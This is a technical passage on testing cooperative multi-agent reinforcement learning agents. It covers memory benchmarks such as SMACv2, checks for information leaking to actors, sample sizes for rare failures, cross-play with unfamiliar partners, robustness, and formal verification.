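Ellis and colleagues then redesigned the benchmark as SMACv2. It draws unit types and starting positions at random in each episode, and gives each unit its own sight and attack ranges instead of uniform ones. Clock-only agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps, even those where ordinary agents won often.

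This is strong evidence that SMACv2 agents need their observations, but not that they need memory or information from teammates. Ellis and colleagues use the term "meaningful partial observability" only for cases where one agent observes something that matters to a teammate's choice and that the teammate can't work out from its own observation. In SMAC, units see further than they can shoot, so an agent can do well by approaching and attacking whatever it sees.

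They therefore added a harder version, in which the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it while it is within range, but each teammate can see that enemy only with probability p. They also removed the list of permitted actions, which would have revealed the enemies within range. The agents came close to solving the task in several cases with p = 1, but struggled with p = 0. The gap between these results reflects both the value of the missing information and any failure to learn to manage without it.

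Agents can also rely on a convention instead of their observations. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices. Agents with memory and observations scored 9.97. Agents with neither still scored 9.23, because the team had settled on choices that were easy to predict. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules, every kind of agent scored below 5.

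The researchers then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycle and predict the next action. Reactive agents did worse, and agents without observations failed. The same networks learned to use memory once no fixed convention could succeed.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest check of existing benchmarks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained agents with MAPPO and with IPPO, a similar method in which each agent has its own critic. With each method, they trained both reactive agents and agents with recurrent memory, using ten random seeds. In the original Overcooked, where agents see everything, they used only IPPO.

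Their main measure is the memory gap,

Δ = J(memory) − J(reactive),

where J is the average test return. They compared runs that shared a seed, a scenario and a training method, and counted memory as beneficial if the gap was statistically significant and the memory agents' actions depended on their histories.

To measure such dependence they used conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

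H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so I is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Below, o_i is agent i's latest observation, a_i is its action and h_i is its history up to the previous step.

- **History–action relevance (HAR)**, I(h_i; a_i | o_i), is how much an agent's history helps to predict its action once its latest observation is known.
- **Observation–action relevance (OAR)**, I(o_i; a_i), is how much the latest observation alone helps to predict the action.
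- **Private information flow (PIF)**, I(h_i, o_i; a_j | h_j, o_j), is how much one agent's information helps to predict a teammate's action, beyond the teammate's own information.
- **Action–action coupling (AA)**, I(a_i; a_j | o_i, o_j), is how closely two simultaneous actions are related, given both latest observations.
- **Directed action information (DAI)**, (1/T) Σ_t I(h_i; a_j | h_j), is how much one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, given the teammate's own past. It averages over the T steps of an episode.

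The researchers divided each quantity by the total uncertainty it could explain, which put it on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, they divided HAR by H(a_i | o_i). They then shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and repeated the calculation. A result counted as meaningful if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data.

| Scenarios | Memory raised the return | PIF above baseline | AA above baseline | DAI above baseline |
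|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
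| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

SMAX is a simplified simulator of StarCraft combat. In MaBrax, agents control different parts of one robot's body, and in Overcooked they share a kitchen.

Memory raised the return in only 43% of the 37 scenarios, although HAR exceeded its baseline in all of them. The particle worlds were the only group in which every scenario met all four criteria, and the counts imply that at most eight scenarios did so overall. The largest memory gap among the particle worlds was 14.84, in Speaker-Listener, where one agent knows the goal but cannot move, and the other must find it from short messages.

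The 43% figure may underestimate the share of tasks in which memory helps. The original Overcooked is fully observable, and excluding its five scenarios raises the share to exactly half. In nine of the eleven scenarios from the second version, memory agents had a lower median return than reactive ones. An agent with memory can always ignore it, so these lower returns suggest a difficulty in training and don't rule out that memory could help.

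The figure could also be too high, because a recurrent network can use its memory to count time steps. Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, including 2s3z, where a clock-only policy was enough in the original StarCraft benchmark. The two simulators differ, so these results don't contradict each other. But the audit didn't test a clock-only policy, so its results don't establish whether the SMAX agents used memory to infer hidden facts or only to keep time.

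### Problems with the information measures

Comparing returns gives better evidence than the information measures. A reactive policy cannot use its history, so its true HAR is zero, but on one Overcooked layout the estimate was 0.17 for reactive agents and 0.09 for agents with memory. For a four-legged robot in MaBrax, the estimate was 0.46 for reactive agents trained with IPPO and 0.02 for those with memory.

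A likely cause is that the estimator treats similar observations as identical. The history then helps identify the exact observation and so appears to influence the action. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this because it also destroys the real link between observations and actions.

A more basic problem with PIF is that its exact value is zero for separate actors. Each actor chooses its action from its own history and latest observation, so nothing a teammate knows can improve the prediction once that history and observation are given. Positive estimates must come from approximations in the calculation. The rise in PIF between the two versions of Overcooked, from one scenario in five to nine in eleven, may reflect observations that are harder for the estimator to handle, although Tessera and colleagues take it as support for the measure.

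DAI can be positive for separate actors because it leaves out the teammate's latest observation. In Speaker-Listener, the speaker's earlier choices reach the listener through that observation. A more direct way to test whether a teammate's private information is valuable is to give agents each other's observations and measure how much their return rises.

Even an exact HAR can be high when the agent infers nothing. Suppose a Dec-Tiger agent always listens three times and then opens the left door. After any given sound, it might listen or open, and only its history determines which. Its HAR on the scale from 0 to 1 is 1, although it ignores everything it hears. Also conditioning on the time step t gives I(h_i; a_i | o_i, t), which is zero for this agent.

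Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures are diagnostic tools rather than pass-or-fail tests, and that the measures describe the learned policies, not everything the environment makes possible.

### An unsuitable task or a failed training run?

When agents with memory earn the same returns as reactive agents, either the task doesn't reward memory or training failed to exploit it, and the returns alone can't show which. In the 2025 paper, for example, Tessera and colleagues found that reactive agents matched agents with memory on Hanabi and concluded that the game doesn't adequately test memory. The audit found the same pattern but attributed it to IPPO and MAPPO making poor use of recurrent networks.

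A recycling task used by Lyu and colleagues is a clearer case of failed training. Two agents collect items while keeping their batteries charged, and large items need both agents at once. Each agent sees only its own battery level, so it has to use its history to estimate its partner's level. A reactive policy can't be optimal here, but none of the methods they tested learned to collect the large items. A developer who compared only the trained agents might have rejected a suitable task.

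*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) suggests a way to separate the two explanations. It calls a task "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state get more reward, other things being roughly equal. In the paper's version of Battleship, an agent can be given the result of its last shot alone, a grid of all its past hits and misses, or that grid plus the ships' positions. The grid of past shots gives a network without memory everything a perfect memory would hold. If agents score higher with that grid than with the last result alone, memory is valuable in this task, even if no recurrent network has learned to use it.

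A performance gap between two agents may have nothing to do with what they observe, because agents often differ in other ways. In several robot-control tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that observed part of the state outperformed memoryless agents that observed all of it. Wider networks and more parallel simulator copies also generally improved results.

### A procedure for choosing test tasks

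These findings suggest the following order of work.

1. Write down the hidden fact, when an agent can observe evidence of it, and when the agent must act on it.
2. Train four kinds of policy with the same method and amount of experience. The clock policy receives the time step and the agent's identity. The others receive these too, along with the latest observation (reactive), the whole history (memory) or the global state (state-informed). An advantage for memory then can't come from counting steps.
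3. Give the critic both the histories and the state, because the bias of a state critic could make a suitable task look unsuitable.
4. Tune each policy's training settings, repeat the training with several seeds, and compare the returns of the actors running alone.
5. Measure whether the memory policy's actions depend on its history, given the latest observation and the time step. Apply the same estimator to the reactive policy, whose true value is zero, to see how large the estimator's error is.
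6. If memory brings no advantage, give the reactive policy a hand-made summary of the history, or write a policy by hand. If either beats the ordinary reactive policy, the task rewards memory and the training failed.

### Reading the results: two robots and a sign

Suppose two robots push a crate along a corridor to a junction. One branch is open, left or right with equal probability, and a sign at the corridor entrance shows which. Each robot misreads the sign 10% of the time, independently of the other, and can't see it from the junction. The corridor is too narrow for a robot to record what it read by moving to one side. The team succeeds only if both robots push towards the open branch.

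Without memory, the robots' best strategy is to always push towards a pre-agreed side, which succeeds half the time. If both remember the sign and follow it, they succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Robots that know the state always succeed. The table shows what a developer might find in this task and some variations of it.

| Situation | Clock | Reactive | Memory | State-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
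| Original task, all training succeeds | 50% | 50% | 81% | 100% |
| The sign stands at the junction | 50% | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| The left branch is always open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The sign is blank | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Original task, memory policy fails to learn | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Original task, state-informed policy fails to learn | 50% | 50% | 81% | 50% |

If all training succeeds on the original task and a policy with memory outperforms the reactive policy, then remembering the sign helps on that task. If the sign stands at the junction, the robots need to observe it but not remember it. If the left branch is always open, they don't need to observe anything.

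A memory policy that fails to use the sign earns the same return as one given a blank sign. The large gap between the memory and state-informed policies therefore shows only that the hidden fact is valuable, not that the robots could have inferred it. A hand-written policy that remembers and follows the sign can tell the two cases apart. It scores 81% on the original task, which proves that the task is suitable, but it can't beat 50% if the sign is blank.

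The memory policy can fail here even with an unbiased critic. Suppose both robots have learned to always push left. If one of them starts to follow the sign, the team succeeds only when the left branch is open and that robot reads the sign correctly, so success falls from 50% to 45%. Following the sign improves the team's success rate only if the partner also follows it at least about 12% of the time. Training can therefore get stuck on the pre-agreed side, much as it does in the Climb Game.

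The dependence on history also differs. When robots follow the sign, the history removes all uncertainty about which way they will push at the junction, so HAR, which is scaled from 0 to 1, is 1. When robots always push left, there is no uncertainty to remove, and HAR becomes 0/0. Tessera and colleagues had to leave several MaBrax values undefined for this reason.

If a state-informed policy scores below the memory policy, its training must have failed, because knowing which branch is open is at least as useful as remembering an unreliable reading of the sign. Its 50% score therefore doesn't indicate how well an agent could do with better information, and the developer should retrain the policy before using it as a reference.

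## Testing the agents as they will be deployed

Even on a well-chosen task, a test can overstate what agents can do alone if it gives them information they will lack in deployment. Switching off the critic doesn't rule this out, because the program that runs the actors usually also holds the global state in memory. A tester therefore has to establish the information boundary between what a deployed agent's own sensors, clock and memory provide and everything else in the program.

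### How privileged information can reach an actor

The action mask, a list of the actions an agent can currently take, is one common way for hidden information to reach an agent. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that the StarCraft benchmark SMAC supplies this list and stops with an error if an agent chooses an action that isn't on it. The list includes attacking a particular enemy only when that enemy is within range, so it can reveal an enemy that the agent's simulated sensors don't show.

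Ellis and colleagues hid enemies from some of the agents in the harder version of SMACv2. This made little difference to the results while the action mask was in place. They suspect that the agents put a high probability on attacking, since the mask would block the attack until an enemy came within range.

The formal model in *TANDEM* also adds the list of available actions to each agent's observation. Saleh Abadi and colleagues assume that this list is always correct, even when noise corrupts the rest of the observation. A real firefighting robot would have to work out the list from its noisy camera. A fair test would therefore use the robot's own list, with any errors it contains.

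Normalisation can also carry information between agents. Many networks rescale their inputs by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. Batch normalisation computes both from whatever inputs the program processes together. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes an image classifier whose training batches always contained two images from each of 16 classes, so the other images in a batch helped to identify the right answer for each one. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) found that networks can learn to use batch statistics as a communication channel, and that replacing these with fixed statistics from the whole training population removes the channel.

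In Dec-Tiger, suppose the program codes "hear-left" as −1 and "hear-right" as +1, then processes both agents' sounds together and subtracts their average. Each agent receives 0 if the two sounds agree, and −1 or +1 if they don't. An actor that also receives its own raw sound could therefore work out what its partner heard. The pair could then follow the rule for agents who pool their sounds, which is worth 15.20, compared with 5.69 for the best rule given earlier for separate agents. Freezing statistics such as this average at the end of training prevents the leak.

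Agents that share one set of network parameters still need separate memories. A programming error can give them a common memory or carry one episode's memory into the next. Shared random numbers are easier to overlook. Two Dec-Tiger agents that each pick a door at random get an average reward of −57.5, but if the program gives both the same random number, they always pick the same door and average −15. Agents on separate machines couldn't match their choices this way unless the developers also synchronised their random numbers.

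In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) build the separation into the software interface. Language models write the agents' policies as computer programs. Each program receives only its player's local observation and private memory, and two copies of the same program keep separate memories.

Finally, simulated sensors may give clues that real sensors would not give. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports three such flaws in its own test tasks: a camera frame captured one step late, a resting pose that revealed a hidden mass, and sub-millimetre contact traces.

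### Checking the boundary directly

A tester can check for most of these leaks by holding one agent's local history fixed, changing everything that the agent shouldn't know, and comparing its action probabilities. If h_{−i} stands for the other agents' histories, the requirement is

π_i(a_i | h_i; s, h_{−i}) = π_i(a_i | h_i; s′, h′_{−i})

for every action a_i and every pair of hidden situations that could accompany the history h_i. In Dec-Tiger, the check could run as follows.

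1. Choose a sequence of sounds for one agent, such as left, right, left.
2. Put the tiger behind the left door, give the partner any three sounds, and run the complete program with the chosen sequence as the first agent's sensor readings. Save that agent's action probabilities at every step.
3. Put the tiger behind the right door, change the partner's sounds, and run the program again with the same sequence for the first agent.
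4. Compare the saved probabilities, which should match except for rounding errors.

The tester has to run the complete program, including its masks, normalisation and memory. Feeding identical numbers straight into the network would not rule out a leak, because the outputs would match even if those numbers already contained one. Comparing action probabilities is also better than comparing sampled actions, which would need many repetitions to expose a small difference.

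Holding the history fixed matters because an actor's choices should normally depend on the hidden state through what it has heard. An agent that follows the majority of five sounds opens the right-hand door in 97% of episodes when the tiger is on the left and in under 3% when it is on the right, but this difference comes from the sounds and is not evidence of a leak.

The check holds the observation fixed, so it misses clues inside the observation, such as a late camera frame that reveals the hidden fact. To find them, the tester can train a separate program to guess the hidden state from the simulated observations, then compare its accuracy on new episodes with what the real sensors would allow. One Dec-Tiger sound should allow 85% accuracy, so a reliable 95% would mean that the simulator was adding information.

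*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* provides evidence for using such direct probes rather than indirect warning signs. In its experiments, clues of known size were planted in the observations, and the results showed that this can improve ordinary performance scores. A warning signal based on the agent's memory detected a 2 mm clue in 11 of 15 runs but an 8 mm clue in only 4 of 16, apparently because the memory could copy the larger clue and so looked normal again.

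An impossibly high score is another sign of a leak. Separate Dec-Tiger agents can't have an expected total above 15.20, so an average of 18 over thousands of episodes would point to one.

One mismatch in the probabilities proves that information is crossing the boundary, but matches on a sample of histories don't prove that none is, because a leak might affect only histories that the tester didn't try. Running each actor on its own machine, with sensor readings as its only incoming messages, closes most of the routes, although it doesn't remove clues from the readings.

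### Fixing the actors and the test conditions

The test should use the exact versions of the actors that will run in deployment, with all learning switched off and any running averages frozen.

During testing, the agents should also choose actions by the same rule they will use when deployed. Suppose that after hearing five sounds, each Dec-Tiger actor gives 95% probability to the door that most of its sounds favour and 5% to the other. If the program always takes the most probable action, the team averages 3.73. If it samples from the probabilities, the agents choose different doors in 13.7% of episodes and the average drops to −6.82.

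Test environments need to be new to the agents, or memorised details can be mistaken for competence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends training on a limited set of generated levels and testing on levels held back from training, or on the full range. It also recommends disclosing any extra information used in training or testing.

The tester should choose the environments before seeing any results. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) showed how much this choice can matter when they reanalysed published SMAC results in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. QMIX outperformed an older method, VDN, across all 14 maps. On six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference in final performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. Many papers use about six maps, so a similar selection would not have looked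 suspicious.

For the same reason, a developer who keeps the best of many saved versions needs new episodes for its final test.

### Variation between episodes and between training runs

Episodes differ because the environment, and sometimes the actors, behave randomly. Training runs also differ, since each starts from different random parameters and collects different experience. Testing one team for longer reduces only the uncertainty from episodes.

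Suppose a developer trains R teams and tests each in E episodes. If σ_run is the standard deviation of the teams' true averages and σ_episode is the typical standard deviation within a team, the variance of the overall average is

σ_run² / R + σ_episode² / (R·E).

More episodes shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. Suppose half the runs of a training method for Dec-Tiger produce a team that listens five times, and the other half produce a team that opens a pre-agreed door. The teams' true averages are 3.73 and −15, so the method's average is −5.63. Testing a single run over a million episodes would give almost exactly 3.73 or −15, never −5.63. With ten runs, the standard error is still about 3 points, however many episodes each team plays.

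Whether a test should measure variation between episodes or between training runs depends on the claim it has to support. An operator who will deploy one particular team needs many episodes with that team and can ignore the failures of discarded teams from other training runs. Someone who wants to show that one critic trains better agents than another needs several training runs, as does a developer who plans to retrain the team regularly. The error bars for *TANDEM* cover 100 episodes from one training run per method, so they meet only the operator's need.

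Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third reported no measure of uncertainty at all. Their proposed protocol has these defaults:

- ten independent training runs for each method;
- 32 test episodes at each check during training, with a check every 10,000 steps;
- 320 further episodes with the best version found during training;
- 95% confidence intervals, first over the episodes of each task and then over the training runs when combining tasks.

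Ten runs is a compromise between reliability and cost. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* accepts five, and recommends reporting the median so that one unusual run can't distort the result. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparing averages over five runs produced false positives more than half the time, so a change with no real effect could easily look like an improvement. Five runs may still be enough to detect a very large difference, if the developer reports the uncertainty.

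Gorsane and colleagues recommend combining scores across tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters before averaging. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it is a poor summary for safety because it could omit two disastrous runs out of ten. A developer who plans to retrain should also report the worst run and test each new team before deploying it.

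### Using the global state to grade and group episodes

A tester may use the global state to judge whether the agents met a requirement and to group the episodes by the facts hidden from the agents, as long as none of that information reaches them. Without this grouping, the share of test episodes in which each hidden fact holds can determine the result.

Suppose the tiger is behind the right-hand door in 90% of the test worlds. The table compares a team that always opens the left door with one that listens five times and follows the majority.

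| Team | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Average in this test | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens left | −50 | 20 | 13 | −15 |
| Listens five times | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 |

The team that ignores the tiger has the higher overall average, but grouping the results by the tiger's position shows that this team fails whenever the tiger is on the left. If the deployment odds differ from the test odds, the tester can also reweight the group averages to match, without running new episodes.

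This works only if each group contains enough episodes. A purely random test might include very few cases of a rare hidden fact, so it is often better to generate a fixed number of episodes for each important value and weight the results afterwards.

An average can also conceal failures that are equally common in every group. The team that listens five times scores 10 in 94.7% of episodes, −60 in 0.07%, and −110 in the 5.2% where the agents open different doors. This failure rate is the same whichever side the tiger is on, so neither the overall average of 3.73 nor the averages by hidden state show the failures. The tester therefore has to count violations of the requirement separately from the reward.

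Sorting by the agents' histories would explain these failures. They occur exactly when one agent's majority points left and the other's points right. The evaluator can see this in the joint history, but neither agent can detect it.

### How many episodes a low failure rate requires

The large losses make even the average hard to measure. The five-listen team's episode scores have a standard deviation of 26.7 points, so 320 episodes give a 95% interval of about ±2.9 around the average. Narrowing this to ±0.5 would take about 11,000 episodes.

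A rare failure needs a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p after a test without failures, this probability must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate below 0.1%, this gives 2,995 episodes.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
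|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 320 | 0.93% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The sample sizes of 32 and 320 episodes in the protocol above are reasonable for estimating average returns, but they are too small to establish a very low failure rate. The five-listen team would have an 18% chance of completing 32 episodes without ever opening different doors.

The tester must fix the number of episodes in advance. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 4,740 episodes in total to support the same 0.1% claim. A tester who planned for only 2,995 can't keep adding episodes until the figures look acceptable. The episodes must also be independent. Replaying one simulated world with slightly different sensor noise mostly repeats the same evidence, and the steps within an episode don't count as separate trials.

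The bound applies only to the tested team in the tested mix of conditions. Suppose a dangerous hidden fact is present in 1% of worlds. A test of 2,995 episodes would include it about 30 times, and 30 successes would show only that the failure rate in those worlds is below about 10%. Similarly, if ten trained teams share the 2,995 episodes, each team's roughly 300 episodes can rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

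Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high, because a fleet that completes 1,000 episodes a day could fail once a day on average.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents trained together can settle on habits that work only with each other. This does no harm if the team will always stay the same, but if one of the agents may later work with a replacement or another developer's agents, the test has to include such partners.

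When an agent that listens five times in Dec-Tiger is paired with one that listens three times, the second agent opens a door while the first is still listening, and the episode ends. The mixed team averages −3.68, although the two kinds of agent average 3.73 and 0.05 when paired with their own kind. Both agents are competent and have the same goal, but they follow different rules for when to act.

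Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the standard measurement for two-player games. Researchers train several teams separately and exchange their members. If J(π_1^1, π_2^2) is the return when player 1 comes from the first team and player 2 from the second, the cross-play score of the two teams is

½ [ J(π_1^1, π_2^2) + J(π_2^1, π_1^2) ].

If agents score much lower with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones, this suggests that they depend on arbitrary conventions. Chirra and colleagues report such gaps in the kitchen game Overcooked V2. The table compares agents that trained only with copies of themselves with programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

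| Kitchen layout | Self-trained agents, own partner | Self-trained agents, partner from another run | GPT-6 Astra's programs, own partner | GPT-6 Astra's programs, partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 198 | 191 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 213 | 211 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 138 | 137 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 152 | 150 |
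| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 214 | 177 |

On four of the six layouts, self-trained agents that scored at least 145 with their own partners scored below zero with partners whose training differed only in the random seed. Testing only the original teams would not have revealed this. The scores of GPT-6 Astra's programs fell far less, so the task doesn't require agents to rely on private conventions. The model wrote and revised each program using only games among that program's own players, but it was instructed to make the programs work with independently produced partners.

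Partners from other runs of the same method are still a fairly easy test, because they share many habits. Chirra and colleagues call success with them necessary but not sufficient. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired one agent with three partners trained by another method in a navigation task. Scores dropped sharply for most methods, except the paper's own, which trains agents with deliberately varied partners.

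Different implementations of the same method may matter less. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 teams with 22 versions of Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, on a cooperative card game called Yokai. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 and pairs from different versions 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. They had first discarded half of the versions because those agents scored poorly even with their own partners. The result therefore applies only to competent teams, and it covers only one method and one game.

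Eight teams form 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each team appears in seven of them, so one weak team lowers seven scores. The same problem weakened the p-values in the tests of critics for ad hoc teamwork. Wolski and colleagues make the pairs independent by using each team only once when they calculate confidence intervals within a version. This leaves only four pairs from eight teams, so an accurate result requires more training runs.

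### Changed sensors, teammates and cues

A team can also fail with its usual members if conditions change. For example, the Dec-Tiger team that listens five times depends heavily on how well its agents hear.

| Hearing accuracy | Average total | Episodes in which the agents open different doors |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents 85% | 3.73 | 5.2% |
| One agent 85%, the other 75% | −5.15 | 12.5% |
| Both agents 75% | −13.02 | 18.6% |

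*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such changes. The researchers trained teams under normal conditions on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, then froze the policies and tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances corrupted observations, some replaced part of an agent's behaviour with random or harmful actions, and one varied physical properties such as mass. Each disturbance to observations or actions had a weaker form applied to every agent and a stronger form applied to a single agent.

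For each disturbance, they measured robustness, which is the return while the disturbance continues, and resilience, which is the return when an episode starts from the disturbed situation but conditions are normal again. A drone team might fly steadily in constant wind yet be unable to regroup after one violent gust, so each property needs its own test.

The study comprises 82,620 experiments, one for each combination of five training seeds, 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and 27 test conditions. Teams that performed well in normal conditions also tended to cope with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. Good performance under noisy actions was a poor predictor of performance under noisy observations. Results with every agent disturbed were also a poor predictor of results with one agent badly disturbed.

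Li and colleagues call these kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that correlations between different kinds are weaker than those within a kind, not that they are zero. A tester should still try each kind of disturbance that deployment may bring, both on the whole team and on single agents.

The study also found that MAPPO coped better with noisy observations and MADDPG with noisy actions. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO's advantage partly to its central critic, but that can't explain the difference because MADDPG uses central critics too. They explain MADDPG's advantage more plausibly: it keeps adding random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, which gives the agents practice in recovering from it.

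Adjusting the training settings raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These figures probably overstate the gains, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the same measures they then reported. A developer who tunes a team against one set of disturbances should keep others for the final test.

A change in the link between a visible cue and the hidden state can be harder to notice, because every sensor still works normally. Suppose the simulator always draws a scratch on the floor in front of the tiger's door. Agents that avoid the scratched door score 20 without listening. If scratches in the real building are unrelated to the tiger, both agents still choose the same door, but they are wrong half the time and their average score falls to −15. Holding an agent's history fixed wouldn't expose this problem, because the scratch is a legitimate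 part of what the agent sees.

Testers can remedy this by creating test worlds in which they set the cue and the hidden fact independently, then sorting the results by both. An agent that relies on the cue will succeed when it matches the hidden fact and fail when it doesn't.

Even the clock can be such a cue, which is why clock-only policies did well on many of the original SMAC maps. Ellis and colleagues trained a network to predict QMIX's value estimates, once with all the usual information and once with only the time step. Using only the time step increased the error by at most 7% of the average value on the original maps they tested, but by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps, which have random starts.

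### Failures that the reward doesn't reveal

Some methods train agents to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate safety cost, such as a count of collisions, below a limit. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied what happens to teams trained this way when an attacker tampers with some agents' observations. In simulated robot control and driving, the safety cost could rise substantially while the task reward stayed at its normal level.

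The simulated attacker had full access to the trained networks and the global state, so the study describes a severe case rather than a typical one. It still shows that a team can become less safe without becoming less successful at its task, a change that someone monitoring only the reward would miss.

Zhu and colleagues suggest monitoring safety costs alongside the reward, and comparing the costs that occur with those the system predicted. A test report should give reward and safety cost separately, with a limit for each, under normal conditions and under every disturbance. The evaluator can calculate the safety cost from the global state in a simulator, but that state is unavailable in deployment, so the operator has to decide beforehand which sensors or logs to use to measure the cost.

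## Proving properties of the deployed policies

After 2,995 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%, and the tests don't show which untested situations might cause failures. Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement holds in every case in a defined set, including cases no tester would think to try. The program that constructs the proof, called the verifier, needs a mathematical model of everything outside the network, and the proof applies only to systems that match this model.

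Dec-Tiger is small enough to verify by listing every case. If each agent listens five times, there are 32 possible sequences of sounds for each agent and two positions for the tiger, or 2,048 cases. Running the actors on all of them could prove that each agent always opens the door opposite the majority of its sounds. It would also show that the agents violate the requirement never to open different doors, because they do so in half of the cases. These cases have a total probability of 5.2% if each sound is correct 85% of the time, and the verifier can compute that figure without the sampling error of a test.

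As in the trajectory formula, the critic plays no part in this calculation, so its inputs don't affect the proof.

### A model of what the agents observe

A requirement such as "no collision" concerns the global state, whereas an actor's input is an observation. The proof therefore has to follow a loop in which the state produces an observation, the actor turns the observation into an action, and the action changes the state. For one agent without memory, the loop is

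s_{t+1} = f( s_t, π(g(s_t, z_t)) ).

Here f stands for the rules of the environment, g is the observation model, and z is anything else that affects the sensor, such as the lighting. In Dec-Tiger, g amounts to a single number, the 85% accuracy. Nobody can write down g for a camera, so researchers train a network to generate the image the camera would record in each state. They then verify the loop with this network in the camera's place.

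Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that a guarantee proved on a model holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. For a car that has to brake in an emergency, their program divides the possible starting states into cells, searches each cell for a crash by simulation, and tries to prove the remaining cells safe. With greyscale images it settled every cell, whereas an earlier verifier left 38% of the state space undecided. With colour images it settled more than 80%. These figures include cells where the program found a crash, so they are not the share of safe states.

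Researchers disagree about how much variation the image model should allow. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, generate one image for each state. They argue that the random inputs of earlier image generators have no physical meaning, so a verifier must allow for images the camera would never record. Akinwande and colleagues object that a single image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. Their model has a few inputs that represent physical conditions, so the proof covers a stated range of those conditions.

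The second approach is more useful to an operator, because a proof that assumes one fixed level of light gives no assurance when the light changes. But neither approach limits how far a generated image can differ from the real one. Geng and colleagues train their generator partly so that the controller reacts to generated images as it would to real ones, on average over the states. The average difference in reaction can be small even if, in some state, the real image would make the car brake too late.

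### One decision or a whole trajectory

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish methods that check a single decision from methods that check whole trajectories. A single-decision check needs the actor f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The actor violates the requirement if

f(x) is in Y for at least one x in X.

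Suppose a robot stands one metre from an obstacle and must not drive forward. Its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.4 metres, so X is every reading d from 0.6 to 1.4. The actor gives "forward" a score of 2d − 3 and "left" a score of d − 1, and takes the action with the higher score.

A common kind of verifier computes the range of each score over all the readings. If the lowest score for "left" is above the highest score for "forward", that proves "left" scores higher on every reading.

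| Readings | Score for forward | Score for left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 | −1.8 to −0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | Undecided |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | −1.8 to −1.0 | −0.4 to 0 | Never drives forward |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | −1.0 to −0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | Never drives forward |

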